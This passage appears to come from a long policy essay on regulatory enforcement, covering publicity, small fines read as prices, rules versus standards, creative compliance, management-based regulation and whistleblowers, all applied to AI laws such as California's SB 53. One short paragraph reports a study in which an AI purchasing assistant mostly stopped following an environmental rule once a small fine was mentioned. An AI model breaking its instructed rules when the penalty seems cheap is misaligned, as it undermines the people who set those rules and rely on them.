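Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers hire the auditors of their own software, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, though it doesn't show that their bias audits are false. Assigning auditors centrally would remove much of that reason. Repeating the audits would be harder, because the second auditor would need the same software and data. To repeat a safety test of a frontier model, the second auditor would need access to the version that the developer tested.

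### Publicity

The US federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces it regulates each year. In 2009, it began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how firms respond when they read about a neighbour's violations.

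In a region where the cutoff for a press release was $40,000, a factory with penalties of $39,000 and one with penalties of $41,000 probably had about equally bad safety problems, but only the second qualified for a press release. If other factories near the second improved more than those near the first, publicity is the likely reason. Companies could not aim for a penalty just under the cutoff, because OSHA had not announced the cutoff. The comparison in Johnson's 2017 draft used penalties within $10,000 of the cutoff and inspections up to three years later. It counted violations only from inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, since publicity might affect how many workers complained.

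A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. A typical OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's paper. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The releases also led to fewer injuries, so firms did more than prepare for inspections. Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements at workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

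These estimates are indirect because OSHA's offices applied the cutoff loosely, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. The effect of one release therefore has to be scaled up from a smaller difference between cases above and below the cutoff, which also magnifies any error. Penalties near the cutoff were also unusually large. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above it, and the average penalty was about $4,600. The study shows what publicity adds to a large penalty for serious violations, and a press release about a missing form might have much less effect.

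Publicity can work by warning firms about the regulator, as the fines on American paper mills seem to have done. But Johnson found that bad publicity improved workplace safety only where labour unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. If firms had only been afraid of OSHA, they should have improved everywhere. Most likely, bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and employers improve early to avoid those demands. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

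The force of publicity as a sanction therefore depends on what other people can do to the company. Under an AI law, these people might be employees who threaten to leave or businesses that could switch to another developer. People harmed by a model may have little influence if they are not the developer's customers. Because there are few frontier developers, each should at least hear easily about an enforcement action against another, whereas factory managers might not hear about one in the next county.

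### When a fine is read as a price

The best-known evidence that a small fine can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon, but the contract mentioned no consequence for lateness. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres never introduced one.

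| Period | Late collections per week, average centre with the fine | Late collections per week, average centre without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late collections of children roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. The sample was small, but lateness rose at all six of these centres. The fine was also low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter cost.

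"A Fine Is a Price" gives one explanation in its title. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without feeling guilty. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

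Their other explanation, which does not depend on guilt, is that the fine led parents to believe the centre was lenient. Because the contract did not mention lateness, parents did not know how harshly the centre might react to it. Suppose coming late is worth 20 shekels to a parent, but she believes that each late collection carries a 1% chance that the centre will expel her child, which would cost her the equivalent of 3,000 shekels. The expected cost is 30 shekels, so she comes on time. A 10-shekel fine then convinces her that the centre will never do anything worse. Coming late now costs her 10 shekels and is still worth 20, so she comes late. When the centre drops the fine, she still believes it is lenient, so she has even less reason to come on time.

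Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was right. Both suggest that people are most likely to treat a fine as a price when it is small and fixed, when paying it settles the matter, and when they had previously held back out of decency or fear of something worse. The study also qualifies the common view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Parents knew that the centre would notice if they were late, but certain detection did not reduce lateness, because the fine was worth paying.

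A French town got the opposite result with a different design. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied late collections at 32 municipal leisure centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. From January 2013, the town charged parents €1 to €10 per quarter-hour of lateness, depending on their income, and warned that it could exclude the children of persistent latecomers. Parents had helped design the system, and the town justified it by the burden lateness placed on staff. Late collections fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96.

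This evidence is weaker than the Israeli study because there was no control group and the researchers had to estimate the 2012 figure from the records of only 11 centres. They also can't separate the effects of the higher charges, the consultation and the threat of exclusion. But either explanation is consistent with the difference between the two towns, because the French parents heard why lateness was wrong and still had something worse than a fine to fear. The town had not excluded anyone by the time of the study, so any effect exclusion had came from the threat of it.

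Fines should backfire less often on companies than on parents. A company normally has lawyers who can look up the maximum penalty, so a small fine is less likely to reveal that the worst outcome is mild. If a company already treats compliance as a business cost, a fine has little guilt to remove. Fines on companies can also bring bad publicity, lawsuits and, under some laws, harsher treatment next time, so paying does not necessarily end the consequences. The American paper mills, where fines reduced violations, are better evidence about companies than the parents are.

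The explanation based on fear of something worse could still apply to firms, because it depends on what people learn from a fine. Mill managers apparently learned from the fines that regulators were stricter than they had assumed. In Haifa, parents may have learned that the centre was more lenient than they had feared. The first penalty under an AI law could have either effect, depending on what companies expected. If providers are preparing for the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, a first fine of €100,000 might lead them to relax. A much smaller fine from South Korea's ministry could make companies more careful if they had expected the ministry to do nothing.

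A similar pattern has appeared in AI agents, although it is not evidence about how companies behave. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models acting as purchasing assistants to follow an environmental rule. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut one model's compliance from 100% to 34%, while five others still complied every time.

### Combining the tools

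In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of measures. Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though that result varied with the type of study and estimate. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

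The finding about punitive sanctions is compatible with the paper mill study. A meta-analysis averages over many settings, so some fines can work well even if the average effect is not statistically significant. Schell-Busey and colleagues also defined corporate crime broadly, so their average covers very different offences. They suggest that regular inspections work best with a cooperative or educational element aimed at the industry. This fits the Californian inspections, where Levine lists the inspector's advice as one possible reason for the improvement.

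The evidence for combining tools calls for some caution. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low". Braithwaite's mostly admiring reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), notes that the studies behind most of the review's tests have limitations. Agencies may also be more likely to use several tools at once when they have more money or political support, and those advantages could explain part of the success.

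Even so, combining enforcement tools could plausibly work better, because each tool can supply what another lacks. In Gujarat, honest audits made the worst plants easier for the regulator to find, and the audits mattered because the regulator was willing to punish those plants.

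## Does technical detail make a rule easier or harder to evade?

No matter how often a regulator inspects a firm, it can punish the firm only if it can show that the firm broke the rule. The rule's wording affects how hard this is to show.

### The case for detail

In the early 1980s, US law barred anyone over 60 from piloting a commercial airliner. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares this rule with two other ways to ground pilots who have become too dangerous to fly. One would bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other would use long tables showing which combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements disqualify a pilot.

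Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe younger ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" looks closer to the lawmaker's aim, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables could be clear and accurate, but they would take a lot of work to use.

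The age limit is by far the easiest to enforce. An airline knows in advance whom it may employ, and the regulator can prove a breach with a birth certificate. Under the risk standard, both sides would need medical experts. Suppose a case costs the regulator $5,000 under the age limit and $200,000 under the risk standard. With an annual budget of $1 million, it could bring 200 age-limit cases or five risk-standard cases. Clear wording therefore makes punishment more likely once the regulator has detected a breach, even if the maximum penalty stays the same.

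Diver points out that adding detail to a rule can eventually reduce compliance, because people struggle to find and apply the provision that covers them.

He also reports that many regulators prefer to keep penalties vague when the real ones are modest. This was only the regulators' opinion, but it fits one explanation for what happened at the Israeli day-care centres, where parents may have feared an unknown consequence more than a small fine. By the same logic, China's labelling measures, which name no penalty, might deter companies more than if they named a small one.

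Detail also costs money to produce. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that lawmakers pay to work out a rule's content before anyone acts, while companies and courts work out what a standard requires later, case by case. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall from the 37th case on. If technology changes so fast that the lawmaker must rewrite the rule every year, about that many cases must arise each year for the rule to stay cheaper.

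The cost argument favours detailed rules for labelling AI images, because many companies face the same question. It gives less support to a detailed rule for testing frontier models, because few companies train them and the right way to test one may change from year to year.

However, a small industry can also have more influence over how a regulator interprets a standard. *Rules versus Standards*, a later paper with almost the same title as Kaplow's, argues that a firm that is large relative to its market may deliberately do less now to get a more lenient requirement later. If the law required "reasonable" testing, for example, each frontier developer would have a reason to keep its tests short, since regulators would probably judge reasonableness by common practice.

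Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The rule "Nobody over 60" is simple and settled in advance, while a court applying a broad standard may have to weigh dozens of factors. A rule that has become too complicated may therefore need to be simplified, not replaced with a standard.

### Keeping to the letter of the rule

A precise rule also lets a firm work out exactly what it can get away with. The legal sociologist Doreen McBarnet uses the term "creative compliance" for conduct that meets the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The best-known examples come from tax, but creative compliance can happen wherever a firm has a reason to avoid a rule and can afford good advice. Suppose a law requires a label on every image that an AI system "generates". A company could build a tool that starts from a stock photograph and replaces nearly everything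 in it, then argue that the tool only edits images.

A creative complier, unlike a firm that complies only symbolically, may go to great trouble to change its conduct, but not in the way the lawmaker intended. If its reading of the law is correct, it has done nothing illegal, so its expected penalty is zero however high the maximum is. Raising the fine could even encourage creative compliance, because it makes a lawful way around the rule more valuable.

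Numerical thresholds give companies an obvious way to evade a rule. Massachusetts requires plants to report on their toxic chemicals only if they use large quantities. If a plant's use falls just below the threshold, its reported releases drop to zero, though it may be releasing almost as much as before. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research at Harvard, found that up to 40% of the apparent fall in the state's toxic releases may come from plants dropping out of the data in this way. Some of these plants may have reduced their use for ordinary business reasons, but the public figures would be just as misleading.

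California's SB 53 has a similar threshold, since it requires transparency reports only for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It is fairly easy to prove that a model passes this threshold, because the state can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is.

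Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each of which averages 400 trillion operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach the threshold after about 145 days. If the developer stops after 140 days, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 operations and the model falls outside the law. The last five days would probably have made little difference to what the model can do, so the public would lose the report without being much safer.

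The developer couldn't avoid the rule by calling the last five days "fine-tuning", because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and modifications. But it might stop training early and let the finished model reason for longer before each answer. That also uses computing power and can make the model more capable, but it isn't training.

The leading developers have little reason to evade the rule by staying under the threshold. They would have to give up far more than five days of training, and publishing a report is a small burden by comparison. A company that would only just cross the threshold is more likely to stay under it.

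The threshold will also become outdated even if nobody tries to avoid it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so they may no longer have to report a model that they once would have. The California Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the Legislature has to adopt it. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly.

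California could also extend the law to "any model of similar capability". That would cover the 140-day model, but the company and the state would have to argue about what counts as similar. The number was useful because it avoided that argument. Diver has the same difficulty with exempting healthy pilots from the age limit. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test of how much weight a pilot can lift is clear but has little to do with flying.

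Narrow definitions create similar gaps. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes injury or major property damage, so a near miss may go unreported.

### When broad standards are more consistent

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found signs that detailed rules made nursing home inspectors less consistent, so lawmakers who accept some evasion in return for consistency may not get it. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including requirements to respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". Most American inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state rules. The Braithwaites initially thought the Australian standards were too vague to work, and apologised for them when they met American regulators.

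To test the standards, an experienced nurse rated each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria during the official inspection, without discussing the ratings with the government's team of two or three inspectors. For each standard, the nurse and the team chose between "met", "action required" and "urgent action required". They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

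The American studies that the Braithwaites cite found much less agreement about which rules a home had broken:

| Place | Homes inspected twice | Time between inspections | Agreement on breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all the breaches found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules cited by the first |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the breaches found |

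These figures exaggerate the difference between the countries. The Australian percentages include cases where both sides agreed that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only breaches. Suppose two inspectors each cite 10 of 500 rules, with no overlap. They agree on 480 rules, or 96%, but score zero on the American measure. The best American result also came from the study where both teams visited at the same time, as in Australia.

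The Braithwaites have a partial answer. Fewer than half the homes met 12 of the Australian standards, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as about passes. So Australian inspectors were probably more consistent, but it is unclear by how much. The Braithwaites accept that their conclusion could be wrong, since all the studies were small and had design flaws.

Their explanation comes from watching 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not check a thousand rules in one visit, so they formed a general impression of what was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. They might find one breach, several or none, depending on how hard they searched. One inspector said that they used 10% of the state rules repeatedly and most of the others never. Pharmacists tended to find problems with drugs, and nurses tended to find problems with nursing. Lawmakers had added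 rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but having more rules to choose from gave inspectors more discretion.

The Australian teams could discuss the evidence on every standard. They listed good and bad points for each one and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. If they did not have enough evidence, they had to go back for more.

The detailed American procedures were easier to game. Managers knew which records inspectors would check, so they could prepare the right paperwork. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, a nursing home could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. American administrators said, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." In Australia, managers didn't know exactly what inspectors would look for, so they had more reason to improve the care itself.

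The comparison can't show whether the breadth of the Australian standards mattered more than their small number. Earlier researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of professionals rate nursing homes on 11 criteria, with a reasonable reliability of 0.78. A short list of precise rules might therefore have worked well too, as Kaplow's distinction between timing and complexity suggests. Training probably also helped, since 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards.

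Inspectors can be consistent and still miss the same problem every time. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not watch this on their first visit, so they missed such errors.

Broad standards would be harder to use for frontier AI than for nursing homes. An inspector could ask residents whether a nursing home felt homelike, but it is harder to tell whether a developer has tested a model enough, and regulators have had little time to develop a shared view. A regulator could still copy the Australian procedure by keeping its list of requirements short and requiring its staff to discuss the evidence on each one and explain their conclusions to the developer.

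### Rules that firms write for themselves

A third option is to make each firm write its own detailed rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this with telling firms which technology to use or what result to achieve. This approach suits problems where firms differ too much for one method to fit them all and the regulator can't easily measure results. Both conditions seem to hold for severe AI risks. Developers build and deploy their models differently, and a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a developer was careful.

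US food safety rules require a meat or fish processor to identify the hazards at each stage of production and the points where it can control them. The processor then sets a limit for each point, such as a maximum temperature, and decides how to monitor it and what to do if something goes wrong. It must also keep records so that inspectors can check whether it follows its plan.

The obvious danger is that firms will write plans that are cheap to follow. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a duty to act on a plan discourages honest planning. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million. It will look for one if planning costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it discovers a hazard that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected value of what it finds becomes

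0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm would rather not look for the hazard. A penalty for failing to plan can change this only if it is large enough. If planning costs $50,000, the expected penalty must exceed $150,000. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the firm would have to believe it had more than a 15% chance of paying the full amount. Even then, it could save money by writing a plan that leaves out the hazard.

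A regulator needs expertise to notice such omissions, and American food regulators often lacked it. Government inspectors were present at every meat and poultry plant, but most could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The fish regulator visited each processor only once a year, and on about half of these visits the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not meet the requirements.

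Laws that require pollution planning have a better record. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in the United States, where 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

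This is surprising because some of these laws demanded very little. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner had to certify each plant's plan, but the plant did not have to carry it out. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants there still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many had probably never thought to look for ways to save money on chemicals, and found some while planning.

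According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), the Massachusetts law followed a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and industry agreed to it to avoid outright bans on some chemicals. Plants may also have cut their releases partly because they feared that the threat of bans would return.

Bennear's data come from the plants' own reports, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting, as with the Massachusetts thresholds. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of planning law, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Still, the extra steps to prevent pollution suggest that at least part of the improvement was real.

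SB 53 is this type of regulation, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it has written. Letting developers write the detail uses their knowledge of their own models and lets them update their methods faster than a legislature could. But safety tests are less likely than pollution plans to uncover savings. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable release, so its incentives are closer to those of the firm that would rather not find the $2 million hazard.

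The duty to follow the framework also makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first stops after three weeks, it has clearly broken its framework and the state can seek a penalty. If the second tests for three days, the state would have to prove that three days was inappropriate. The more careful developer is easier to punish, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less next year.

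Publicity, however, could discourage vague frameworks. Massachusetts kept plants' plans confidential, but SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, so researchers, customers and employees can compare and criticise them. Developers can still redact parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

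## What inside a company decides whether a rule is followed?

A safety framework or a pollution plan works only if people inside the company act on it. Someone has to be able to delay a release or pay for a repair. Companies usually respond to a new law by writing a policy, training staff and appointing an officer. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these steps affect decisions.

### How a policy becomes a legal defence

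In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman asked why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. She argued that companies had responded to a vague law by creating their own offices and policies, and that judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance. She called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes partly from the companies it regulates. Waldman (2020) sets out the stages of this process in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, and they are easiest to follow with a single policy, such as a procedure for sexual harassment complaints.

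The Act forbids sex discrimination but doesn't define it or tell employers how to prevent it, so a company's lawyers and human resources staff have to interpret the law. Because their job is to protect the company, they tend to focus on preventing lawsuits, which is not quite the same as preventing harassment. In 1986 the US Supreme Court suggested that a good complaint procedure might shield an employer from liability. Companies wrote such procedures, and their professional staff shared the idea with colleagues at other firms.

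An employee with a harassment complaint now goes first to a company official instead of a judge. The people who designed the complaint procedure also decide what counts as harassment and whether it happened. If she sues without using the procedure, the company's lawyers can use that against her in court. In 1998 the Supreme Court made this argument a formal defence for employers that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

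At the last stage, judges stop asking whether the procedure works. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a case from 2000. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The policy also didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the supervisor, but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

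In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011) measured how often judges deferred to employers' policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if he or she treated a policy or procedure as a sign of non-discrimination without seriously examining whether it was adequate. Deference increased over the period. Judges deferred most when the employee lacked clout, or when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. A regulator who has to judge whether a developer tested a model seriously is in a similar position.

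Employers won completely in 57% of the cases. Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred, even after controlling for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the court. Deference may not have decided the cases, because a judge who already favours the employer may mention the policy just to strengthen the opinion. But the *Baccarat* ruling shows that a defective policy can help a company even when the court knows about the defects.

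This matters for weak penalties because an accepted policy lowers the chance of punishment after detection. Suppose that serious testing costs a developer $500,000, while an impressive but empty testing policy costs $20,000. The regulator notices a lack of testing 30% of the time and can impose a fine of $1 million, but it accepts nine in ten empty policies as compliance. The developer's expected costs are then:

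| Choice | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No policy and no testing | $300,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Empty policy | $50,000 | $320,000 |
| Serious testing | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The empty policy is the cheapest choice in both columns, so a tenfold increase in the fine makes having a policy more valuable but doesn't make testing worthwhile. With the larger fine, serious testing becomes the cheapest choice once the regulator recognizes about one in six empty policies as empty, but with the smaller fine it is never the cheapest, even if the regulator recognizes them all.

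Courts can fairly easily find out whether a company follows its own policy when they try. In a 1986 case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because its rules barred the employment of relatives, and her husband worked there. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it. A regulator could similarly ask a developer when its safety framework last changed a release decision.

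### Which programmes change conduct?

Some internal programmes do change conduct. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which compared employers' measures to promote women and minorities. Agreements with the government that set hiring or promotion goals and deadlines increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little and may have harmed some groups. The agreements gave the company a measurable target and someone outside to answer to. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, also points out that managers' reworking of a law is not always harmful.

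In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

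These two results can both be true, even though close surveillance implies some threat. A manager who volunteers a commitment probably has some interest in keeping it, and inspections help that manager argue against colleagues who would rather spend the money elsewhere. A manager who signs to make a threat go away has less reason to follow through, because signing has already achieved that goal.

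Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation seems to work worst for the companies that regulators most need to change. These facilities also had the most room to improve, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect bad performers returning to normal. But regulators did not choose at random whom to watch or threaten, so other differences between the facilities could explain part of the pattern. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

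Australia's competition regulator has promoted internal compliance programmes since 1991, partly because it can't take action against enough businesses to influence the rest. It has sometimes forced companies to adopt them. For *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, Parker and Nielsen (2006) surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about how far they had implemented the recommended systems.

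Such a survey checks more than whether a policy exists, but it relies on companies' own reports, and a company could have every recommended system and still fix prices. Comparing the records of companies with and without programmes could also mislead if the regulator forces programmes on companies it has caught, as with comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms.

In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen examined which costs and benefits, as companies perceived them, affected their compliance systems and practices. The study took place just before Australia raised its penalties for cartels, and Parker and Nielsen doubted that giving the regulator "bigger sticks" was the right solution. A higher fine can influence a company's decision only if someone there considers the fine when making it.

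### Community pressure and managers' attitudes at pulp mills

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2005) examines 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. It helps show how much differences inside companies still explain once the law has had its effect. Over three decades, tighter rules and stronger political pressure had brought large improvements and made the mills much more alike. Most mills did more than the law required in several ways.

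Pressure from local communities and environmental activists, along with managers' attitudes to environmental problems, accounted for the remaining differences in performance between mills, while regulation did not. This is compatible with the finding that fines reduced violations at American paper mills, because law and enforcement can raise the performance of a whole industry while other factors determine which mills do best.

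*Social license and environmental protection* describes community pressure as a "social licence". This is the extent to which a company has to meet society's expectations, whether or not they are written into law. In an earlier version of the paper, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton discuss how neighbours and activists can affect a mill's reputation, add to the enforcement it faces, and push for stricter conditions in its permit. So a mill with small expected fines may still have good reason to worry about its smell, because angry neighbours could make its next permit more expensive.

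Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effect of managers' attitudes from that of other differences between companies. A manager may also express green attitudes because the mill has already paid for clean equipment. And neighbours can smell and see some of a pulp mill's pollution, whereas people who live near an AI developer's offices won't notice that it has skipped a safety test.

### Two accounts of privacy officers

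Privacy is probably the closest parallel to AI safety inside technology companies, and researchers have come to very different conclusions about it. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives in charge of how a company handles personal data. The officers saw the law as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of customers' data, and some considered keeping customers' trust their main task.

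Waldman found a much weaker influence on products. He interviewed engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and companies that sell compliance software, and attended industry conferences and webinars. Many engineers made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. Engineers often thought only about which choices to offer users, while privacy officers thought about trust. According to ZDNET's review of his later book, *Industry Unbound*, design teams repeatedly excluded privacy staff, who meanwhile put enormous effort into writing policies.

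The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan began with officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. If one privacy officer in ten has real influence, a sample of leaders will consist mostly of those officers. Waldman's sources may be skewed the other way, because a company that sells software for producing paper trails is likely to emphasize them. Earlier interviewees also referred him to some of the later ones, and may have suggested people who shared their views.

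The two accounts also partly describe different stages of the same work. A privacy officer can persuade the board to adopt a strict policy that the engineers never apply. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but argues that their work often fails to reach the product. Bamberger and Mulligan, however, told the legal scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that they had spoken to engineers and others at the same firms, as well as to privacy officers. Some companies may therefore have connected their privacy officers with their engineers, even if most have not.

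How a company makes money could also affect whether it follows a rule. An officer can argue for better data security on the grounds that a breach would drive customers away. But an officer who wants an advertising company to collect less data is asking it to earn less, and will probably need more authority to succeed.

Bamberger and Mulligan later compared companies in five countries, drawing on almost a hundred interviews (Mulligan and Bamberger, *The Modern Privacy Function*). Their results suggest that more detailed rules may not prevent symbolic compliance. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015, paperback 2024), they report that companies in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous, had the strongest privacy management, while companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, tended towards compliance processes separate from everyday business.

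Edelman's theory suggests nearly the opposite, since it starts with a vague law that companies interpret to suit themselves. The two could both be right if uncertainty strengthens whoever already has influence. When nobody knows how much protection is enough, a powerful privacy officer can argue for a wide safety margin, while a weak one has to accept the cheapest plausible reading. A precise list of documents leaves both officers less room to argue, and a company can pass the list to staff who never meet the engineers. Waldman likewise found that clear privacy rules often concerned procedures that a company could satisfy with a paper trail.

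Five countries are too few to show that ambiguity caused the difference, and Germany and the United States differ from France and Spain in many other ways. For AI laws, the comparison mainly suggests paying attention to what the detailed rules require companies to change. A company must change its product to comply with a rule that every image carry a label, but it may comply with a rule that it document its risk management by changing only the documents.

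### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can often tell whether a company is complying only on paper. An outsider who reads a safety report may not know that the developer tested the wrong version of the model, but the people who ran the test do.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004, to find out who had brought each one to light. They conclude that detection "takes a village". A 2007 working paper by Dyck and colleagues gives these shares for some of the main groups:

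| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets | 6% |

Employees revealed about three times as many frauds as the SEC. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened corporate accounting rules, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases. Afterwards, they found slightly more than half. These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so we can't tell from them what proportion of all frauds employees report.

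Even occasional reports by employees can greatly increase the risk that a company's breach is exposed. Suppose inspectors find a breach 10% of the time, and an employee independently reports it 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. With the same fine, the expected penalty is nearly three times as high as with inspectors alone. The effect could be even larger if an employee is the only person who can prove that a policy isn't followed in practice.

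Reporting an employer is risky, and Dyck and colleagues found that exposing fraud generally did little for a person's reputation, except for journalists who exposed large cases. Employees responded more to money. American law allows people who expose fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep part of what they recover. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud generally.

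Rewards of this kind would be small under many AI laws because the fines are small. If a law paid informants 20% of the fine, the maximum Korean fine would yield about $4,000. California's maximum of $1 million would yield $200,000, which may not be much to a senior AI engineer who risks their career. A legislature that keeps fines low would have to fund worthwhile rewards some other way.

The evidence on rewards does not show how well legal protection would work without them. Protection from dismissal reduces what employees could lose by reporting, while a reward gives them something to gain. It is also hard to protect employees fully. A court can order a company to rehire an employee, but it can't make a rival hire someone with a reputation for reporting employers, and only a few companies train frontier models. Still, protection may be enough for employees who want to report a danger and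 hold back only because they fear losing their jobs. Some AI laws, including SB 53, have whistleblower provisions.

### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

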